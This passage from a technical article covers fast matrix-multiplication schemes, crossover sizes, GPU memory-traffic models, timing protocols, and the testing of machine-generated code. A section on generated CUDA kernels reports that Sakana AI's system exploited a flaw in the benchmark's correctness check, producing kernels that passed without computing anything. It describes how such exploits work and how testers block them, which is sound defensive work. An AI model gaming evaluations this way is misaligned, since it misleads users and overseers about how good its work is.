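Except in the row that includes the basis change, these sizes are calculated from leading terms only. All of them are also calculated for recursion that continues down to single numbers, which practical programs avoid. With Winograd's variant, another level of recursion saves operations only if the half-size blocks have more than six rows. Stopping at 8×8 blocks reduces the operation count for n = 1,024 from 1.69 billion to 1.05 billion.

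A program can also combine schemes, using the 48-product scheme once at the top and Winograd's variant for the blocks. Compared with two levels of Winograd's variant at the top, this needs 48 block products instead of 49 but adds 315 − 165 = 150 block operations. If the blocks have m rows, the combination reduces the total operation count when one block product takes more than 150·m² operations. This happens at about m = 100, or n = 400.

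The 48-product scheme can therefore reduce the operation count at ordinary sizes, despite what the table suggests. But the reduction is only about 1% at n = 1,024, and a single use of the scheme can save at most 1 in 49, or about 2%. Moving the data for 150 extra block operations could easily take more time than the scheme saves.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The same calculation helps with results that have no short table of coefficients. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a method taught in introductory courses solves it in about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps.

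For decades nobody could improve either exponent, and researchers in *fine-grained complexity*, which studies the exact exponents of problems, adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths.

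If the constants were equal, the new 3SUM algorithm would halve the work at n = 2^1250, where n^0.0008 = 2. The shortest-paths algorithm would do so at n = 2^2000, where n^0.0005 = 2. The real constants are far from equal, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden ones "enormous".

The theorem states its scope conditions. The machine is a *word RAM*, an idealised computer that handles numbers of about log n bits in one step. The inputs are integers no larger than some fixed power of n, and the network has no cycle of negative total length. Under these conditions the algorithms are deterministic. For arbitrary real numbers, the theorem assumes a machine that adds, subtracts and compares real numbers exactly in one step. The algorithms are then *Las Vegas* algorithms, which always give the right answer but make random choices, so their running time varies.

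Others improved the exponents within weeks. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowered both deterministic exponents. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler randomised method for 3SUM, with a small chance of a wrong answer.

| Result | Inputs | Randomness | 3SUM exponent | Shortest-paths exponent | Halves the work at n ≈ (equal constants) |
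|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | bounded integers | none | 1.9992 | 2.9995 | 2^1250 and 2^2000 |
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | real numbers | affects running time only | 1.998 | 2.998 | 2^500 |
| Majdoddin | bounded integers | none | 1.9945 | 2.9945 | 2^182 |
| Chan and colleagues | bounded integers | small chance of error | 1.965 | not covered | 400 million |

Chan and colleagues also mention a 3SUM result with an exponent near 1.921, which was posted online by 21 October and verified in Lean but has no human-written paper. If the constants were equal, that exponent would halve the work at about n = 6,500. A crossover size calculated from the exponent alone can therefore go out of date in just over two weeks.

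It can also be wrong by a huge factor, because such bounds often hide logarithms. Chan and colleagues repeat their whole algorithm a number of times proportional to log n to make errors rare. If that multiplies the work by exactly log2 n and the constants are otherwise equal, the method does not beat n² until n exceeds about 2^223. They say that the algorithm "may not be too practical either".

The size at which a new algorithm becomes faster also depends on the algorithm it is compared with. The best earlier algorithm for shortest paths already beat n³ by a factor that grows like 2^√(log n). Any fixed power of n eventually exceeds this factor, so the algorithm with exponent 2.9995 is eventually faster. If the unstated constant in the factor's exponent is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, that happens only when n exceeds 2^4,000,000.

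A proof can also contain size conditions. The central step of the new algorithm multiplies an N×D matrix by a D×N matrix, where D is much smaller than N, and computes only a chosen set of entries in the product. It runs a recursive multiplication scheme but skips every branch that contributes to none of the chosen entries. The first version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams prove requires D ≥ 4 and N ≥ D^18, so the smallest matrix it covers has 4^18 (about 69 billion) rows.

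*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a shorter argument with weaker exponents and a much stricter condition. Its main theorem requires at least d^486 rows for a middle dimension of d, or 2^486 rows when d is 2. Neither condition weakens the final theorems about exponents, which concern only what happens as n grows without limit, but anyone planning to implement either method would need to know its condition.

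### Why the refutations still matter

The hypotheses ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent, so an exponent of 1.9992 refutes the 3SUM hypothesis as completely as 1.5 would. The theorem also uses the same machine model and integer range as the hypotheses. Its algorithm is deterministic, though a randomised one would have been enough because the hypotheses covered those too.

Older lower bounds for restricted models still hold. For example, a program that can only add numbers and take minimums needs about n³ operations to combine two tables of distances. As with Strassen's method, the obstacle is the lack of subtraction. The new algorithm gets around this obstacle by turning the problem into counting triangles in networks whose edges have no lengths, where it can use ordinary integer multiplication and subtraction.

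Researchers had spent years proving that a faster algorithm for one problem would give a faster algorithm for another. They mostly used these proofs as evidence that problems were hard, but the same proofs now lead from one new algorithm to many others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list faster methods for comparing trees, solving some knapsack problems, and finding the submatrix with the largest sum, among others.

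Some problems lose their lower bound but don't get a faster algorithm. For example, if 3SUM had needed n² steps, then checking whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line would have needed n² steps too. That lower bound no longer follows, but the implication doesn't turn a faster 3SUM algorithm into a faster way to check the points, so whether one exists is now open. The hypotheses about logical satisfiability, another foundation of the field, are unaffected.

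The follow-up work by Chan and colleagues also removed some of the original scope conditions. It gave deterministic algorithms for real inputs. It also extended the improvement to sums of any fixed odd number of terms, which the first paper had left open, but this extension is for bounded integers and uses a randomized algorithm.

Small changes in exponent are common for matrix multiplication itself. By August 2026 the best upper bound on ω, the exponent for very large matrices, was 2.371177, down from 2.371339. With equal constants, that change would halve the work only near n = 2^6,200. OpenAI's bound of 9/4 in October was a much larger drop. It is about 0.56 below Strassen's exponent, so even a method with a leading constant of a million would overtake Winograd's variant at around n = 2 billion. Because this gap is so wide, the constant affects the crossover size much less than it does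 for the 48-product scheme.

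## Measuring memory traffic and running time

The crossover sizes so far were calculated as if every operation took the same time, but block additions keep a processor waiting for data. A block addition performs only one operation for every three numbers it moves, whatever the block size. An ordinary multiplication of two m×m blocks can perform up to about 2m/3 operations per number moved, so the gap grows with block size. For m = 4,096, the multiplication can perform up to about 2,700 operations per number moved, 8,192 times as many as the addition.

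Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can perform about 80 arithmetic operations on 32-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one such number to or from its main memory. The GPU's arithmetic units therefore run at less than 1% of their rated speed during a block addition. An estimate of running time has to count the numbers moved as well as the operations.

### How little data a multiplication can move

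Suppose the fast memory holds M numbers and the matrices are much too large to fit in it. Apart from constant factors, the least possible memory traffic is

```
ordinary method       n³ / √M
Strassen's scheme     (n/√M)^(log2 7) · M
```

Hong and Kung proved the first bound in 1981. A later proof by Irony, Toledo and Tiskin, which is easier to picture, divides the computation into phases in which the processor moves M numbers. In one phase, the processor can use at most 2M entries of A and 2M of B, because each entry was either in fast memory at the start or arrived during the phase. It can also contribute to at most 2M entries of C, because each partial sum must either stay in fast memory or go out to slow memory.

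Each multiplication a_ik·b_kj can be represented as a unit cube at position (i, j, k). The cube's projections onto the three coordinate planes mark the entries of A, B and C it uses. A solid whose three projections have areas x, y and z has a volume of at most √(xyz), so one phase can contain at most (2M)^(3/2) multiplications. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications, and dividing this by the maximum per phase and multiplying by M gives about n³/(2.8·√M) numbers moved.

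This argument doesn't work for Strassen's scheme, whose products involve sums of entries and so don't correspond to single cubes. The formula comes from following the recursion down to blocks with about √M rows, which fit in fast memory. This gives (n/√M)^(log2 7) block products, each of which moves about M numbers. Showing that no reordering of the same operations does much better is harder. Ballard, Demmel, Holtz and Schwartz proved this in 2011 by drawing the computation as a network that links each number to the numbers computed from it. In Strassen's network, any large group of numbers has many links to numbers outside the group, and the values on those links take up space in fast memory or have to move. A phase therefore can't perform much more than M^1.4 operations.

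Strassen's bound is smaller than the ordinary one by a factor of (n/√M)^0.19, so on large enough matrices his scheme can move less data as well as do less arithmetic. At practical sizes, the factor is close to 1. The H100's largest cache holds 50 MB, or about 25 million 16-bit numbers, so √M is about 5,000. For n = 8,192 the factor is only 1.1, and the constants that the bounds leave out matter much more. The bounds can rule out impossible claims about traffic, but predicting a running time requires counting the data a particular program moves.

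### One level of Strassen's scheme on an H100

For the SXM version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 67 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It also lists 1,979 teraFLOPS, marked with an asterisk, for bfloat16 on tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying small matrices. In a white paper with preliminary figures for the same chip, NVIDIA gives both 1,000 and 2,000 teraFLOPS and explains that the higher rate uses a sparsity feature, which relies on matrices having zeros in a regular pattern. For matrices without this pattern, the right figure is half of 1,979, or about 989 teraFLOPS.

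For n = 8,192, one level of Strassen's scheme works on blocks with 4,096 rows, each containing about 16.8 million numbers. If the program performs the 18 additions separately, each one reads two blocks and writes one, so 54 blocks move in total. In return, the scheme saves one block product of about 137 billion operations. At the datasheet rates, the times are:

| | 32-bit | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
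| 18 block additions | 1.08 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Block product saved | 2.05 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Ordinary method, total | 16.4 ms | 1.11 ms |
| One Strassen level, total | 15.4 ms | 1.51 ms |

The scheme takes 6% less time than the ordinary method in 32-bit arithmetic, but 36% more in bfloat16. Halving the size of the numbers halves the time for the additions, but tensor cores make the multiplications about 15 times faster, so avoiding a product saves much less time.

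The term "32-bit" can be ambiguous. The H100 has a format called TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with fewer significant digits. NVIDIA advertises it as a way to speed up single-precision matrix multiplication "with zero code changes". Without the sparsity feature, TF32 runs at about 495 teraFLOPS, so avoiding one product saves only 0.28 ms, while the additions still take 1.08 ms. A speedup measured for Strassen's scheme against true 32-bit multiplication may therefore disappear when the user's library switches to TF32.

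The table assumes that every addition goes to main memory, which is reasonable here because the three blocks in a bfloat16 addition take up 100 MB, twice the size of the cache. It also assumes peak rates, which programs rarely reach. *Tawa* (2025), a compiler for GPU code, reached up to 79% hardware utilization on matrix products of similar size, about the same as Nvidia's library. At 79% of peak, the saved product in bfloat16 would take 0.18 ms, still far less than 0.54 ms.

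### Fusing the additions into the multiplication

Performing the additions separately causes unnecessary memory traffic. The block a11 appears in four of Strassen's seven products, and a simple program reads it from main memory each time. *Fusing* combines several steps into one pass over the data, so that intermediate results stay on the chip.

*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that does this for many schemes and machines. For Strassen's scheme, the framework reads the four blocks of A once, computes the left-hand factors of all seven products, and writes them out, which moves 11 blocks. Doing the same for B moves another 11. During the multiplication, it adds each finished piece of a product directly to the outputs that need it, so only the four blocks of C go to main memory. The total is 26 blocks instead of 54. The framework does not fuse the input sums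 into the multiplication as well, because avoiding repeated work would then take far more on-chip memory than a GPU has.

A simple rule shows what fusing achieves. The saved product takes n³/4 operations, and moving k blocks means moving k·n²/4 numbers. If the chip performs q operations in the time it takes to move one number, the scheme saves time when

```
n  >  k · q
```

On the H100, q is 80 in 32-bit arithmetic and 591 in bfloat16. The break-even sizes are:

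| Implementation | Blocks moved (k) | Break-even n, 32-bit | Break-even n, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 separate additions | 54 | 4,300 | 31,900 |
| Input sums grouped, output sums grouped separately | 33 | 2,600 | 19,500 |
| Output sums fused into the multiplication | 26 | 2,100 | 15,400 |
| As above, with the sums for B prepared in advance | 15 | 1,200 | 8,900 |

The last row applies when B stays the same over many multiplications, like the weights of a trained neural network.

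At n = 8,192, fusing the output sums increases the saving in 32-bit arithmetic from 6% to 9% of the running time. In bfloat16, it reduces the loss from 36% to 11%. Preparing B in advance brings the scheme almost to break-even. These estimates somewhat overstate the running time of fused code because they assume that the stages run one after another. A program that loads data for one stage while multiplying in another can spend less time waiting for memory. The 26 blocks include writing C, which the ordinary method must also do.

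The rule also explains why a result on one GPU may not hold on another in the same family. Zhu and colleagues ran their bfloat16 tests on Nvidia's H20, which they list at 148 teraFLOPS and 4 terabytes per second. Its q is 74, so fused Strassen should break even at about 1,900 rows, compared with 15,400 on the H100. The H20 is unusually well suited to fast schemes because it multiplies much more slowly than the H100 and has slightly more bandwidth.

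Some matrix products are too small or too thin for any fast scheme to help. When moving the data takes longer than the ordinary method's arithmetic, reducing the arithmetic saves no time, so Zhu and colleagues' program uses the ordinary method. On the H100 in bfloat16, this happens for square matrices below about 890 rows. It also happens when a 128-row matrix multiplies an 8,192×8,192 one, because the processor reads the whole large matrix for relatively little arithmetic.

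When the sums are grouped, the 48-product 4×4 scheme would need slightly less memory traffic than two levels of Strassen's scheme, even though it has many more additions. Once a program has a set of blocks on the chip, it can form any number of sums from them without more traffic, so the traffic depends on the number of products, not additions. With each matrix split into 16 blocks, the 48-product scheme moves 16 + 48 blocks for A, the same for B, and 16 for C, or 144 in total. Two levels of Strassen's scheme, carried out in one step with 49 products, move 146.

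Perminov warns that fractional coefficients add significant overhead in hardware, but multiplying by ½ takes almost no extra time if the processor is waiting for data anyway. A bigger obstacle is that the fused version has to keep pieces of all 16 output blocks on the chip at once. Zhu and colleagues took their schemes from AlphaTensor's published tables, which don't include the 48-product scheme for ordinary numbers. The comparison is therefore a prediction from their traffic model and still needs to be measured.

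### AlphaTensor's hardware-tuned schemes

Fawzi and colleagues didn't need such a model when they tuned AlphaTensor's schemes for speed, because part of each scheme's score was its running time measured on the chip. According to Google DeepMind, the schemes tuned for Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU v2 multiply large matrices 10–20% faster than the algorithms commonly used on the same hardware.

Much of that gain probably comes from Strassen's method rather than the search. Both the tuned schemes and two levels of Strassen's method replace 64 products with 49, which would make the multiplication 31% faster if additions and data movement took no time. *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2020) compares hand-written Strassen code for the V100 with cublasSgemm, Nvidia's 32-bit library routine. One level was up to 1.11 times as fast as cublasSgemm, and two levels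 with extra workspace were 1.19 times as fast. These figures are in the same range as AlphaTensor's, but the software and matrix sizes may differ, so they can't show which is faster. The search's contribution is only the tuned schemes' advantage over two levels of Strassen's method on the same chip.

D'Alberto (2023), in *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster*, argued that the machine-found schemes were not yet ready to replace Strassen's and complained that reports of them gave no absolute performance figures, such as operations per second. A new program can be some percentage faster than a slow reference program and still be slower than a good library.

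The schemes tuned for one chip did less well on the other, so neither set is certain to be the best choice on a newer chip. A user with a newer chip should time several schemes of the same rank on it.

Later measurements suggest that the implementation matters more than the choice of scheme. On two GPUs and three CPUs, Zhu and colleagues' framework was between 12% and 56% faster on average than AlphaTensor's own implementation. Since the framework took its coefficients from AlphaTensor's tables, most of the difference must come from how the programs move data and choose a scheme for each shape. AlphaTensor's implementation exceeded the ordinary method's theoretical peak on a few very large matrix products, but it was often slower than an ordinary library on small ones.

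### What recent implementations achieved

*Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels*, presented in June 2026, introduces SubCuber, a compiler that turns Strassen-like schemes into GPU code. It chooses which steps to fuse based on the GPU, the matrix size and the number of recursion levels. On the A100 and H200 GPUs, SubCuber's code was up to 12% faster than Nvidia's cuBLAS and CUTLASS libraries with one level of recursion, and up to 22% faster with two. Earlier implementations were at most 8% and 16% faster, respectively.

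These numbers are plausible because they stay below the limits set by the multiplication count. One level replaces eight products with seven, so it can be at most 8/7 − 1 = 14.3% faster than an equally well-written ordinary program. Two levels can be at most 30.6% faster. If a measured speed-up is larger, some of it must come from something other than the scheme, though the measurement may still be correct.

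One result in Zhu and colleagues' May 2026 study exceeds the limit. With a single level of Strassen's scheme in bfloat16 on the H20, their program was 3% to 17% faster than cuBLAS on square matrices. At the top of that range, either their multiplication code must have been better than cuBLAS for that size, or the two programs ran under different conditions. Timing an ordinary multiplication written with the same tools would show how much of the gain comes from Strassen's scheme.

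The main experiment covers 960 matrix shapes taken from three large AI models. The baseline on each machine is the strongest available library: cuBLAS or CUTLASS on the GPUs, Intel's MKL, OpenBLAS on an AMD processor, and Arm's own library. The average gains range from 7.5% on the H20 in bfloat16 to 17.9% on the ARM processor. These averages include the shapes for which the program fell back to ordinary multiplication. For only the shapes that used a fast scheme, the H20 average is 11.1%. Both averages are legitimate, but a user with a mixture of shapes should expect a gain closer to the average over all shapes.

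In complete models, the gains for the *prefill* stage, in which a model processes its input before generating output, averaged 18% on the A100 in 32-bit arithmetic and 12% on the H20 in bfloat16. For these tests, Zhu and colleagues prepared the sums for the weights in advance. They did not test bfloat16 on the A100. According to white-paper figures, that chip's tensor cores run at 16 times its ordinary 32-bit rate, so the 18% gain is weak evidence of how the A100 would do in bfloat16.

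Better tuning can save as much time as a fast scheme, without changing the number of multiplications. In *CUDA-L2* (2025), a language model trained by reinforcement learning writes ordinary half-precision multiplication code for the A100. Across 1,000 configurations, the code was 22.0% faster than torch.matmul, the function that most PyTorch programmers call. It was 19.2% faster than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library, but only 11.4% faster than a version of that library that tries several routines and keeps the fastest. The gain over torch.matmul is nearly twice the gain over this last baseline, so choosing a weak baseline can greatly inflate the reported gain.

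Older studies show how much fusing has reduced the break-even size. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) reports that Strassen's scheme should beat the ordinary method from n = 16 if only operations are counted. The CPU and GPU studies it reviews showed speed-ups only from sizes between 896 and 20,000, which it attributes to the reading and writing of intermediate matrices. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) reports that the best earlier GPU code needed at least 7,168 rows to break even. That project reduced the size to 1,536 with the same seven products by fusing the additions into the multiplication.

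Ordinary matrix multiplication code on CPUs already copies pieces of each matrix into a compact layout before using them. In *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016) showed that a program can add blocks together during that copy, which removes most of the extra workspace and some of the traffic. Benson and Ballard (2014), in *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication*, had already beaten vendor libraries at modest sizes, so fast schemes were practical on some CPUs well before machine-found ones appeared.

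### A timing protocol

The baseline should be the current version of the vendor's library, with automatic tuning switched on. Even this can be a poor baseline on some machines. In a forum post titled *cuBLAS batched FP32 SGEMM dispatcher picks suboptimal kernel on RTX 5090 (sm_120)*, a user reported that one build of cuBLAS used a slow 32-bit routine on that GPU but good ones on two others. The tester should also time the best available Strassen program, to see whether the new scheme improves on Strassen's, and an ordinary multiplication written with the same tools as the new scheme, to separate the effect of the scheme from the quality of the code.

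It helps to report every program's *effective rate*, which is 2n³ divided by the running time. This is the rate at which the ordinary method would have to work to finish in the same time. A fast scheme's effective rate can exceed the chip's rated peak, but one level of Strassen's method can't exceed 8/7 of that peak. If an ordinary program appears to run above the peak, the likely cause is a faulty timer, a wrong datasheet figure or a lower precision than the tester intended.

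Both programs must use the same number format for the inputs, the sums and the stored intermediate results. The tester should also measure the errors of the exact program that was timed, because changes made for speed can affect accuracy. AlphaTensor's implementation, for instance, rounds its intermediate products to a shorter format to reduce traffic. Zhu and colleagues keep them on the chip at higher precision and measured about 17% lower relative error. A comparison can also become uneven when one program includes a saving unrelated to the number of multiplications. In an 8-bit format, Zhu and colleagues' program merges the conversion to 8 bits with the first set of sums, which improved performance by up to 46% on matrix products with few rows.

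The tests should include matrix sizes that do not divide evenly. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) times a partial version of the scheme against a standard library on an Apple M2, using 256 sizes from 64 to 16,384. All of them are multiples of 64, so they divide evenly at each of the three levels of recursion. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of rows in steps of 512. Neither set includes a size such as 8,193, where a program has to pad the matrices or handle the last row and column separately. A program that pads to the next power of 2 would do about seven times as much work at 8,193 as at 8,192. The tests should also include thin matrices, since they reach the memory bandwidth limit sooner.

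A benchmark should report peak memory use alongside each running time. In the bfloat16 example with n = 8,192, the matrices A, B and C take about 400 MB. The 14 prepared factors add another 470 MB, and seven unfused products would add 235 MB. If the GPU's memory is nearly full, this workspace may force the user to process less data at a time, which can cancel the gain in speed. Dumas and colleagues mention a version of Strassen's method that needs no extra workspace, but its leading constant is 8, compared with 6 for Winograd's variant.

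The tester should discard the first few runs, because the program may still be compiling code, reserving memory or choosing a routine. After that, the tester should alternate between the programs over many runs and report the median and the spread. Runs need to last long enough for the chip to reach its normal temperature and power use. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, poor use of the cache pushed the H20 to its power limit, and its clock speed fell from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz, an 11% drop that is about as large as the saving from one level of Strassen's scheme.

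The timing of calls can also affect the measured gain. *CUDA-L2* reports a gain over the automatically tuned library of 11.4% in offline mode and 15.9% in server mode, where calls came at random intervals. A test should use the call pattern that the user's application will produce.

Finally, the tester should repeat everything on several machines with different values of q. An H20 and an H100 make a good pair in bfloat16, because the traffic model predicts a gain at 8,192 rows on the H20 and a loss on the H100. If both predictions hold, the model is a reasonable guide to other chips. If the scheme is faster on both, the program is probably hiding more of its memory traffic than the model assumes, and the tester can confirm this with the chip's counters of data moved.

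## Testing generated code and heuristics beyond their test cases

A multiplication scheme is correct if it satisfies a finite list of equations. Most generated programs have no such list, so a search has to evaluate them with tests. A program can pass every test and still fail in use, because the test may not measure what it seems to measure, the program may rely on a condition that holds only in one setting, or the test inputs may differ from the real ones.

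### Kernels that passed without doing the work

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to rewrite operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as CUDA *kernels*. Kernels are programs that run on a GPU, and CUDA is Nvidia's language for writing them. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

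The typical speed-ups in the technical report were much lower. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark for generated kernels. The median speed-up was 1.34x over all tasks and 1.52x over the 186 tasks where the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The abstract names only two kinds of operation with speed-ups of 50x or more.

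Outside users could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they had escaped the correctness check. By 24 February the company had apologised and confirmed that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Before the announcement, the company had already thrown out some results because the kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, but closing that loophole left others open.

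*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update of the benchmark, describes a common exploit of this type. The test runs the PyTorch reference, which leaves its answer in GPU memory. The generated kernel then receives the same block of memory for its output and returns without writing anything. The test reads the reference's answer from that block, reports a perfect match, and records a running time close to zero.

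A tester can block this exploit by filling the output memory with an invalid value before each run, and by running the generated kernel before the reference. Different defences are needed for programs that contain a CUDA kernel but never call it, getting the answer from an ordinary library, and for programs that do their work in a GPU queue the timer doesn't measure. The lab recommends that a person inspect any output with a high score, because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the old ones.

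### Repairing the benchmarks

Some KernelBench tasks were easy to pass even with a sound evaluator. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 of them when it used the benchmark. One of these tasks averages the output of the softmax function. Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading its input is correct, but its speed-up is not evidence that the system can write a fast softmax. In other tasks, the outputs were so close to zero that an incorrect kernel returning only zeros could fall within the test's tolerance.

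Many tasks were also so small that fixed overhead could hide speedups. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. If launching the kernel took a fixed 0.010 milliseconds of that, a program that did the remaining work twice as fast would look only 13% faster. In version 0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged this task so that it took 6.97 milliseconds, and aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on all the simpler tasks.

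The update also lets testers draw inputs from several distributions, although the default is still the standard normal. The choice matters for softmax, which uses the exponential function and can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic when an input exceeds about 88.7. Programs can avoid this by first subtracting the largest input from every input, which leaves the result unchanged. A kernel that skips the subtraction will pass every test on standard normal inputs, because none will come near 88. Draws from the log-normal distribution, one of the new options, exceed 88.7 between three and four times in a million, so a single test with a million entries would very probably expose the missing step.

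The same Sakana AI team later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of their system on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49x. Some kernels had passed the old checks with false speed-ups of 50x to 120x. These averages come from newly generated kernels, so they don't correct the individual February figures, but they show how much flawed tasks can inflate an average.

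Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input shapes and several starting values for the network's weights. Varying the weights catches kernels that are correct only for certain weight values. For example, if a layer adds a constant that is zero in every test, a kernel can skip the addition and still pass.

The best kernels in the new benchmark ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but the search had timed them on only one shape. On other shapes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed-up, while those for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept theirs. Checking correctness on several shapes therefore doesn't show that the speed-up holds on all of them, and a tester also has to time the kernels on new shapes.

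The system also uses language models to filter out faulty kernels before they reach a GPU. On small balanced sets of correct and incorrect kernels, these models classified 73% to 82% correctly. That is accurate enough to save GPU time, but a kernel that passes the filter still needs the real tests.

### Comparing a claim with the hardware

A tester can reject some speed claims without running any code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices in bfloat16 on an H100. At the chip's peak rates, the ordinary method's arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and moving the data takes at least 0.029. The larger figure is the minimum runtime, and a kernel that seems to finish sooner is probably not doing the full computation. A time close to the minimum is also suspicious, since real programs never reach peak rates.

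The limit depends on the method and the number format. One level of Strassen's scheme needs seven eighths as much multiplication as the ordinary method, which lowers the arithmetic limit to about 0.121 milliseconds. In full 32-bit arithmetic, the ordinary method needs at least 2.05 milliseconds, so a kernel that seems to take 0.5 milliseconds is probably using a less precise format.

A speed-up can pass this check without being meaningful. Sakana AI reported a factor of about 57 for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, so the product only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number. For 4,096 rows in 32-bit arithmetic, moving the data takes about 0.04 milliseconds, while treating the diagonal matrix as a full one takes at least 2.05 milliseconds. The ratio is about 51 even at peak rates, so a factor of 57 is physically plausible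 if the PyTorch reference does the full multiplication. The gain would then come from an inefficient baseline, and a programmer who knew the matrix was diagonal could get most of it with one line of PyTorch.

### A sorting step that needs ordered inputs

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched for short sorting routines by adding one processor instruction at a time. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, report a routine for three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version they compared it with. It saves the instruction in the last part of the routine, which takes three numbers A, B and C and computes:

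```
              old step                   new step
1st output    min(A, B, C)               min(A, B)
2nd output    max(min(A, C), B)          max(min(A, C), B)
3rd output    max(A, C)                  max(A, C)
```

The new step leaves C out of the first output. This is safe in the full routine because an earlier step has already put B and C in order. If B ≤ C, then C can't be smaller than both A and B, and the two formulas agree. Trying all six orders of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 shows what happens without the earlier step:

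| A, B, C | B ≤ C? | Old step gives | New step gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | no | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | no | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | no | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

If B and C are out of order, the old step may leave the numbers unsorted, but it never loses one. The new step can overwrite the 1 with a second 2. In the last row, its output is in ascending order, so it would pass a test that checks only the order. A test of a sorting routine also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

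Mankowitz and colleagues state the condition B ≤ C in their text, and it also appears in a comment in the version added to the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project. The published instructions for the step don't include it. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) describes running the published fragment as a complete sorting routine, getting numbers in the wrong order, and then finding the assumption in LLVM's code. Anyone who copies part of a generated program should therefore look for what the earlier parts guarantee and write a check for each guarantee to run during testing.

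Exhaustive testing of the complete routine can amount to a proof. Three numbers can be in 13 different orders, counting ties, and a routine that only compares and moves numbers treats all inputs with the same order alike. If it correctly sorts one input for each of the 13 orders, it sorts any three numbers. Five numbers have 541 possible orders and eight have 545,835, which a computer can still test quickly.

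This argument fails for a program that does arithmetic on the values. For example, a routine might compare two integers by subtracting them, which works for small integers but can overflow for large ones. The argument also fails when floating-point inputs include the value "not a number", which fits none of the patterns because every comparison with it is false.

AlphaDev's other main result, a routine for decoding the variable-length integers in Google's Protocol Buffers format, was tested less thoroughly. It was about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but the search tested its correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. A 64-bit integer has about 1.8·10^19 possible values, too many to try. Someone vetting the routine should look for a proof that it matches the original, or at least test the smallest and largest value of every encoded length, as well as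 invalid and cut-off inputs.

### The shortest program and the fastest one

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and repeats some of them in a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no loop or jump. It turns the comparison results into an index, then uses a small table to look up where each number should go.

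The brute-force search had to cover about 10^32 programs and took a little over three days. Even at a billion billion programs per second, a computer would check fewer than 10^24 in that time, so rules must have excluded nearly all the programs in advance. AlphaDev's own rules allow a program to read and write each memory location only once, and limit it to a subset of the processor's instructions. Neri's loop reads the third number from memory repeatedly, and the table version relies on extra stored data. If the brute-force search used similar restrictions, its result may be true of the programs it considered, but the published claim leaves out that condition.

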